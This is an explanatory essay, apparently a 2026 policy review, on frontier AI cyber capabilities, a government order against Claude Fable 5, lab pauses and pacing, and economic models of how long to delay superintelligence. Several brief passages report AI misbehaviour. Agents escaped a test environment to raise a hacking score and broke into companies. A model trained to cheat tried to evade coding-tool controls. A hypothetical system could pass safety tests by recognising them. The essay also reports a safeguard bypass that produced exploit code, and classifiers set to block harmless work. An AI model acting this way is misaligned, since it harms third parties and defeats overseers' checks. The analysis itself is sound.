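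Neither count includes repairs that partners made to their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one browser version, more than the ledger marks as fixed in total. Companies using Claude Security, a code-scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Their own staff were repairing their own code, but they used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, which suggests that many defenders didn't need Mythos to make a good start.

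Volunteers who maintain open-source software bore much of the burden, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity. Accurate reports also create work. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) is a first-hand account by a hobbyist who maintains a program of more than a million lines and received 372 reports at one in the morning. He spotted no false positives, and his project's policy is to fix any known flaw within 24 hours.

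AI might also speed up patching, but so far its patches are unreliable. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The sample was small, and the models may do better on simpler flaws.

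Garrity also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that he attributes to Anthropic. This is weak evidence either way, because a successful programme would produce the same low number if defenders repaired flaws before attackers discovered them. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and has an interest in the argument.

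Glasswing probably gave companies with large security teams enough time to fix flaws in their browsers, operating systems and other products. The extra weeks helped volunteer-run software much less, because too few people were available to use them. Anthropic's initial budget did not reflect this shortage. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

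### The government order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Selected Glasswing partners received the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to let fewer dangerous ones through. The public release therefore still withheld part of the model's ability. This hindered ordinary programmers and defenders outside the Glasswing programme, such as the Hugging Face staff who could not get their attack log analysed in July.

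Three days after the release, the government went further. Its order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Commentators often cite this as a case of a state restricting a model on safety grounds. The record largely supports them, although the order was an export control and its stated ground was national security.

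The letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and said all eight could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass added no risk. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

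The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives the best argument for the government. Anthropic itself had decided that the model without safeguards was too dangerous for the public, so Fable was only as safe as its safeguards, and any sign that they were easy to bypass was serious. That was a good reason to investigate urgently, but a weaker one for keeping the model from everyone for almost three weeks, when comparing it with its competitors could have shown fairly quickly how much the bypass added.

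The order hurt the people Glasswing was supposed to help. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest, and Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". A group of American organisations got Mythos 5 back after 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. The company gained nothing commercially from the suspension, and its competitors could keep selling their models.

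Anthropic and the government were also in court at the time. Defense One (2026) reported that the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company barred the Pentagon from using its products in autonomous weapons and surveillance. Nothing in the public record shows that this dispute led to the order, but without a detailed explanation, that possibility was hard to rule out.

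### Anthropic's pause on general release

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and would delay training its next model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that he wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve.

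This extends the condition Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview to every new frontier model. The company judges its own filters, so it also decides how long the pause lasts. In June it had judged its filters good enough for Fable 5.

Customers who would have used the next model for programming, research or medicine can still buy existing models, but they go without the next model's improvements for as long as the pause lasts. Nobody seems to have estimated the value of what they lose. Approved security professionals may lose less, because Anthropic promises members of the verification programme it expanded in October access to "new models moving forward".

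Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The rise doesn't refute him, since one day's trading is poor evidence of what a pause will cost. But the company also benefits from pausing, because it avoids the expense of offering a new model to everyone and can answer critics in the AI safety community, whom Nolan describes as its former closest allies. A pause also lowers the chance of another sudden government order.

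### Findings about cryptography

Laboratories can also withhold a discovery that a model has made. In July Anthropic chose instead to publish *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

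Publishing the finding about HAWK carried little risk because HAWK was still only a candidate for a standard, and a cipher is easiest to repair before anyone depends on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly thought this was the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking encryption methods, unless it broke all of them, because the world is already replacing its older methods with ones meant to survive quantum computers.

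By December 2026 the laboratories had become more careful. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, published by Digg that month, relays a New York Times account involving the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The agency reportedly asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

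Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. In their view, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the weaknesses themselves.

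Secrecy is harder to justify for a weak cipher than for a flaw in a browser. Mozilla can repair Firefox privately and then send users the patch, but replacing a widely used cipher requires thousands of companies to change their products, and cryptographers need to know what failed before they can design something better. Until then, the secrecy harms people who rely on the weak method and standards bodies that might approve a related one. An intelligence agency may benefit from the delay, since a weakness few people know about is useful for spying. The companies withholding the results benefit commercially mainly by keeping good relations with a government that had shut down Fable 5 six months earlier. They also keep a research lead over everyone who has not seen the results.

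The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts that laboratories should disclose such findings carefully, but opposes slowing the research. In her December 2026 article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Two laboratories already have such findings, and a third could well make its own. A short period of secrecy could still be worthwhile if the companies used it to warn the people who maintain the affected systems. A pause in research would not warn them or stop anyone outside the two companies from looking for the same weaknesses.

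## Slowing development: from the 2023 pause letter to Anthropic's 2026 delay

A developer can hold back a finished model and still train a better one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and also Elon Musk, who started his own AI company the same year. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause, which no leading laboratory did.

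The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors replied within days that the letter ignored harms already happening. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, synthetic media that reproduce discrimination, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for AI output, but thought that fear of imaginary superhuman minds had drawn attention away from them.

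The criticism that the letter ignored present harms was slightly unfair, since it did mention propaganda and lost jobs. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have left every biased or exploitative system of 2023 in use, but it would not have made those systems worse, so the letter's supporters and critics were mostly competing for legislators' attention.

Amodei argued against a pause in 2023 on the grounds that the models were too weak to learn much from. This is a persuasive argument about laboratory research, but the signatories had also asked for auditors, regulators and liability rules, which people could have worked on however weak the models were. They could also have begun that work without a pause.

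### What changed in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI was doing a good deal of the work in AI research. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. On 4 June Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the report as arguably more important than the government's order against Fable 5 the following week.

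Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Laboratories have used a mild form for years, with models filtering training data and speeding up calculations on their chips. In the most extreme form, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human involved or able to follow the work. No model can do that yet, but Amodei thinks one may be able to soon. He worries that each model will speed up work on the next until capabilities improve faster than anybody can learn to control them.

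On 21 July OpenAI revealed that agents trying to raise their score on a test of hacking skill had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, which made it the first of two companies to stop training that year.

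Amodei asks every frontier company to behave as if the incident had happened to it, and says that similar but milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The incident is good evidence that agents can ignore the limits of a task in pursuit of a score. It is much weaker evidence of how soon more capable agents could do serious damage in the same way.

### The employees' letter

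On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that automated research might accelerate AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing.

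That is a request for the means to slow down, and it leaves open whether anybody should use them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter succeeded in large part because people could sign it without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. He also cites Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The share was much higher among senior scientists.

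Nate Soares of MIRI found the wording too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once, and the engineers would not issue a statement about better commutes. Mowshowitz agrees about the danger but defends the vague wording as necessary to get so many signatures.

In 2023 people mostly outside the laboratories asked them to stop, but three years later the laboratories' own staff asked a government to make slowing down possible. The complaint of Bender, Gebru and their colleagues applies even more to the second letter, which mentions no harm that AI was already causing.

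### What Amodei thinks slowing would cost and buy

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. A joint limit on progress is legally harder, because such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law.

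Altman replied the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also backed the idea, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against slowing two days earlier.

Amodei rejects a stop because it would sacrifice AI's benefits and might give authoritarian states the lead. Slowing down has the same two drawbacks to a lesser degree. The main benefit at stake is medical, since he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he had described the trade-off as accepting economic growth of 9% a year instead of 10% and using the difference to buy "insurance against all of these risks."

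That premium would amount to about a year's delay in every decade. An economy growing at 10% a year becomes about 2.6 times as large in ten years, and at 9% it needs just over 11 years to reach the same size. Most people would hardly notice the delay, but a year is a long time for somebody with a fatal illness. It is a guess that the real premium would be this low.

In return Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists four uses he has for the time:

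- running training and monitoring more carefully, including keeping agents inside their test environments
- training models to behave as intended
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- building better tests, because capable models may learn to look well behaved when they are not

Brittney Ball complains that none of this reaches the people who use the models now. In September Anthropic published an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model to cheat, and the model then repeatedly tried to get around the controls on the company's coding tool. Ball found no warning about such behaviour in the tool's security guide, which describes attacks from outside. She grants that the model was made for research and that the version before the harmful training almost never behaved this way. Even so, a warning would have taken Anthropic very little effort, and it could have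 helped users without any slowdown.

### The commitments of 30 November

In the second essay, Amodei turned part of this into commitments. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the whole passage, including Amodei's statement that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

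The other commitment is a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

Neither commitment stops Anthropic's research. During the six weeks, its staff can keep improving methods and working on existing models. During the 14 days, they can use the previous model for any task the new one is not allowed to do.

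### How much time this buys

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimated the effects with its own model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the training delay adds a median of only 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive. He also estimates how much waiting periods would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and the second, which comes later, is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

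| Waiting period, kept up throughout | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Six weeks shrinks to a few days because only the training run waits. When the run starts in January, it will use whatever better methods the researchers have found since November, and this recovers much of the lost time. What Anthropic cannot recover is the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. A much simpler sum than the group's model gives an idea of the size:

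days lost ≈ length of the delay × extra research speed from the new model

If the new model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), a 42-day delay would lose about 2.5 days of progress. The answer could change with a later model, because if that model made research 50% faster, the same delay would lose three weeks.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Researchers always work with tools two weeks older than the best ones they have. That matters little while people still do most of the research. Once AI does nearly all of it, each delayed model further delays the next, so the delay to the second milestone can be longer than the wait itself.

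Lifland says that these estimates are medians of wide distributions, and that the 2 to 3 days is probably slightly too low. For the 60–90 day figures, he assumed that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he acknowledges is generous. Anthropic promised to wait only after training models that advance the frontier, so some internal upgrades may not trigger a wait. A wait at one company delays a capability worldwide only if that company would have reached it first.

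The model also measures only time. Anthropic's main stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before the next AI model exists, and a company can do that in six weeks even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. Security matters because anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets all its capabilities at once. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends mostly on what Anthropic has improved by January.

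### Critics who want a much longer slowdown

Lifland welcomes the commitments but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. His group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. As a domestic measure, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a waiting period of perhaps nine months.

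The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In September he compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) corrected the slower speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from the point of no return, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. To be generous, he assumes that all progress stops during each wait, which makes his total much higher than Lifland's, but he still finds the total pitiful.

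Amodei's defence is that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Before he wrote either essay, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this reasoning with hypothetical numbers. If things go well 80% of the time when a careful company gets there first, but only 60% of the time when a rival does, the careful company lowers the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

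The arithmetic is right, but every laboratory can make the same calculation with itself as the careful company, in which case none would stop. The calculation also leaves out how a stop might affect others. Häggström wants companies to stop and raise the alarm in the hope that governments and competitors respond, but nobody has good evidence on how they would. Anthropic's smaller steps are weak evidence, since a competitor can match a 14-day wait without giving up much.

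### Anthropic's interest in a slower race

The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. He adds in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve their relative positions.

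Some readers also wondered whether the training delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and be moving on to later stages of training as planned. Another replied that employees would expose such a public deception. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the company's training schedule, although the embedded evaluators might be able to.

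Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies copy, which he calls a race to the top. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic is in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. A theory that safety requires Anthropic to lead will always be convenient for Anthropic, though it may still be true.

Karpf concludes that the industry cannot restrain itself, which is an argument for binding rules. Amodei asks for binding rules too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants a federal law that lets states go further in most areas and does not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for such a law.

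People who think the danger is exaggerated and see no need to slow down have less to fear from a waiting period than from most other measures. The AI Futures Project points out that the rule has the largest effect when AI greatly accelerates AI research. If AI speeds up research only slightly, researchers lose little by using an older model. The six-week training delay, by contrast, means customers get the next model later whether or not the danger was real.

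### China

Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead in AI depends on how large that lead is. Donald Trump answered Amodei's September essay with the slogan that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and argues that requiring models to be tested before release and owners to be able to recall them would also rule out American open-weight models. Chinese models already lead the open-weight market, and developing countries are building on them.

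Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On Lifland's estimates, a 60–90 day wait would use two to five months of that lead, which is acceptable if the lead is close to 12 months but risky if it is close to 6. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for is longer than the whole lead, so he can get it only if China also slows down or the lead grows.

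Tighter controls on chips, which Amodei supports, might widen the gap. The AI Futures Project also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for laboratories that learn largely from American models, but they can also do their own research, so it cannot extend a lead indefinitely. Better protection for model weights, one purpose of Anthropic's delay, helps whether or not the gap grows.

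An agreement would be more reliable. Amodei welcomed the White House's plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not commit either country to limiting training. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but says Amodei asserts rather than shows that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks how large the lead would have to be and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. If a lead of a few months matters less than Amodei thinks, the United States can safely slow development for longer than he proposes.

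### Patients and other present users

Amodei's own forecast makes the medical objection serious. If AI will cure most major diseases within a decade, a five-month delay harms everyone who would have been cured in those five months. They do not get the time back, and many would die before they could benefit from a safer transition.

The waiting period harms patients only later, when the models that follow arrive somewhat behind schedule. It bars Anthropic from using a new model to make AI more capable, but biologists may use that model from the first day. Anthropic's separate pause on general release does more harm to medicine, because it may keep a finished model out of most laboratories. An estimate of the harm from one measure is therefore a poor guide to the harm from the other.

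People who care mainly about the long run have another answer. A commenter on Amodei's 9% remark cites a 2014 essay by Paul Christiano, who once worked with Amodei at OpenAI. Christiano argued that material progress must eventually reach a limit. If so, reaching it a year early adds only one year of prosperity, while a catastrophe on the way could remove all future prosperity. This is a strong argument for anyone who weighs all future people equally.

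Pacing might also bring some benefits forward. Laboratories divide their computing power between developing new models and running existing ones for customers. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of it for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Hospitals and small businesses would then get existing models more easily or cheaply, and the companies would keep earning money. Under the group's nine-month waiting period, the public would probably also get each new model before the laboratory could use it for AI research, whereas now the laboratory can use it first.

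Mowshowitz makes a related prediction that moving staff and computing into safety would increase AI adoption and the companies' sales, because the companies invest less in safety than is good for them. This is likely where customers hold back because they do not trust the models. More computing power will not help much where a hospital lacks the staff or records to use AI. The proposed 70% rule would at least ensure that capacity taken from development went to customers. Anthropic's six-week delay, as Amodei describes it, has no such condition, so the company may use the spare computing for other research.

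## How long to wait: formal models of delay

Several philosophers and economists have modeled the trade-off facing the patients in the last section: people die during a delay, but a later launch may be safer. Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning that AI could cause human extinction, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) finds that people alive today would often live longer on average if somebody launched superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) fairly soon, even at a high risk that it killed them all.

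The calculation takes a person-affecting view, which here means that it counts only people who already exist, so extinction is bad only because it kills everyone now alive. Bostrom leaves the interests of future people for later work. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

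### Launch now or never

The simplest version offers two choices, an immediate launch or none at all. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, new medicine would keep everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises average life expectancy when:

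(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would be acceptable in this model, because a 10% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 140 years. The arithmetic is right, but 140 years is only an average, and nine times out of ten everyone would die at once. The result also doesn't show that the cures would come, or that launching now is better than launching later. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%.

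### When waiting stops paying

A second version lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the lower rate afterwards. The risk of extinction at launch, *p*, falls at a steady rate *r*.

Another year of waiting removes about *rp* of the risk. It also gives people a year of ordinary life, worth *m*₁ as a fraction of the 1,400 years at stake. But a share *m*₀ of them die during the year, and each of those had a 1 − *p* chance of the long life. Waiting stops paying when the gains no longer exceed the loss:

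*rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*r* + *m*₀)

For example, suppose the death rates are Bostrom's 1/40 and 1/1,400, and the initial risk is 20% and halves every five years (*r* = 0.139). In the first year the risk falls by about 2.6 percentage points, while the deaths are equivalent to about 2 points, so waiting is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches about 15%, after about 2.2 years.

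The speed of safety progress has a large and rather odd effect on the answer. The next table changes only that input.

| Time for the risk to halve | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 41% | none |
| 10 years | 26% | none |
| 5 years | 15% | 2.2 years |
| 2 years | 6.5% | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 1 month | 0.3% | 6 months |

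If the risk takes 20 years to halve, waiting a year lowers it by less than one percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so waiting isn't worth it. If the risk halves every month, nearly all of it is gone within six months, and waiting longer gains little. The best wait is longest when the halving time is between these two. Each doubling of the initial risk lengthens the best wait by one halving time. If the risk starts at 40% and halves every five years, the best wait is 7.2 years.

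Missing the best date by a few years matters little in this example. Launching at once gives an average of 1,120 more years of life, and waiting 2.2 years gives about 1,132. Waiting five years gives about 1,117, almost the same as launching at once, but with half the chance of extinction. Anyone who gives even a little weight to the survival of humanity, apart from the lives of people now living, therefore has a good reason to wait the five years. The roughly 12% of people who would die during the wait would lose by it.

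### Discounting

These calculations give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as a year of life now. A decision-maker may instead discount the future, giving later years less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. A successful launch then makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. In the worked example, it is then best to wait until the risk reaches 12.5%, which takes 3.4 years.

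Discounting can also shorten the wait. If life after the launch is twice as good as life before it, an impatient planner wants the better life sooner. At the same 3% rate, waiting would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 20.5%, so a planner facing a 20% risk would launch at once.

### Pausing after the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He supposes weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. With this pattern, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years between building the system and deploying it widely. In some versions, it is also better to speed up the earlier development. He summarizes this approach as "swift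 to harbor, slow to berth". Anthropic's six-week delay, by contrast, came before its next model existed.

Researchers plausibly learn most from the actual system, and Amodei's argument against pausing in 2023 was similar. But a late pause keeps a very dangerous system in a laboratory for months, and the model has no term for theft or escape during that time. A company may also find it hardest to stop at that point, when it has a finished product and competitors close behind.

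Bostrom also lets the planner test the system. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The planner starts with no idea of the risk and treats seven values from 1% to 99% as equally likely, for an average of 50%. Even this weak test is useful, because one pass alone would lower that average to about 20%. But a system that recognised the test and behaved well until its release would pass every time, and the planner would launch early on misleading evidence.

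### Risking extinction for faster growth

In the first model in economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes the economy grow by 10% in each year that it runs, but each of those years carries a 1% risk of extinction. A planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from 10% more consumption. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 against $40,000), and the ratio rises as people get richer.

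In Jones's model, how long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of income brings the same benefit however rich people already are. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, the planner then runs the AI for 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer and accepts a total risk of 33%. Logarithmic utility has a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, but economists usually assume a higher one. With a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years at a total risk of 4%, and with a coefficient of 3 the total risk is 2%. If the annual risk is 2%, even the logarithmic planner never switches the AI on. Jones says both annual risks are "completely made up".

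His second model has a single risk at the moment of launch. This table gives the highest risk the planner would accept:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A cautious planner in this model would accept barely more risk for unlimited wealth than for 10% growth, because extra money is worth little to people who are already rich. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the same planner would accept a risk of more than one in four, because additional years of life do not lose value in the same way. The case for moving quickly therefore rests mostly on medicine, and a laboratory that promises only prosperity has much less justification for taking risks with other people's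 lives.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far stricter limit. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year, they find that a planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. That figure depends heavily on how well off people are assumed to be already. Their results match initial consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum people need to survive, a level at which more growth adds almost no benefit. Jones puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries, which are not far above the historical norm. With 50 in place of 47,000, the same formula gives a limit of about 9%.

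Neither model allows for a delay. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds one to Jones's first model, with growth of 30% while the AI runs. A six-month pause cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases Houlden tried, the pause did slightly more harm than good because it delayed growth. It did more good than harm only when risk aversion was low, and then only if the planner discounted the future little or the pause achieved the larger cut. Low risk aversion favours the pause because a planner who has it values extra wealth enough to run the AI for decades, and over that time a small cut in the annual risk adds up.

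The person who decides may not share the public's attitude to risk. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, quotes Jones as saying that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Growiec and Prettner say the same of political leaders and the heads of laboratories, and add that competition may lead them to gamble even if they would rather not.

### Spending money to reduce the risk

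Society can also pay for safety with money instead of time. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger is spread over 20 years, the amount comes to about $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. The estimate counts only Americans now alive. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

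The $100,000 is what people should pay to remove the whole risk, but real spending would remove only part of it. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk and how much spending would reduce it. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in a third. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP.

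The larger results are hard to reconcile with their starting assumption that a life is worth $10 million. In Jones's central case, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That costs each American about $134,000 and lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model seems to measure the value of a life in units of one year's income but spending in ten-year periods.

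A simpler test still supports spending 1% of GDP, about $300 billion a year. Over ten years this costs about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1% risk, or a sixtieth of a 5% risk. Nobody knows whether the money would lower the risk that much, because no one has spent anything close to it on AI safety. In a talk in August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, "straightforward to justify". That amount would need to lower the risk by only a third as much.

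Spending on safety doesn't make a patient wait for a cure, and taxpayers or AI companies would bear the cost. But Jones compares safety research only with private consumption. A government with $100 billion could instead spend it on hospitals or road safety, which might save more lives.

### If future generations count

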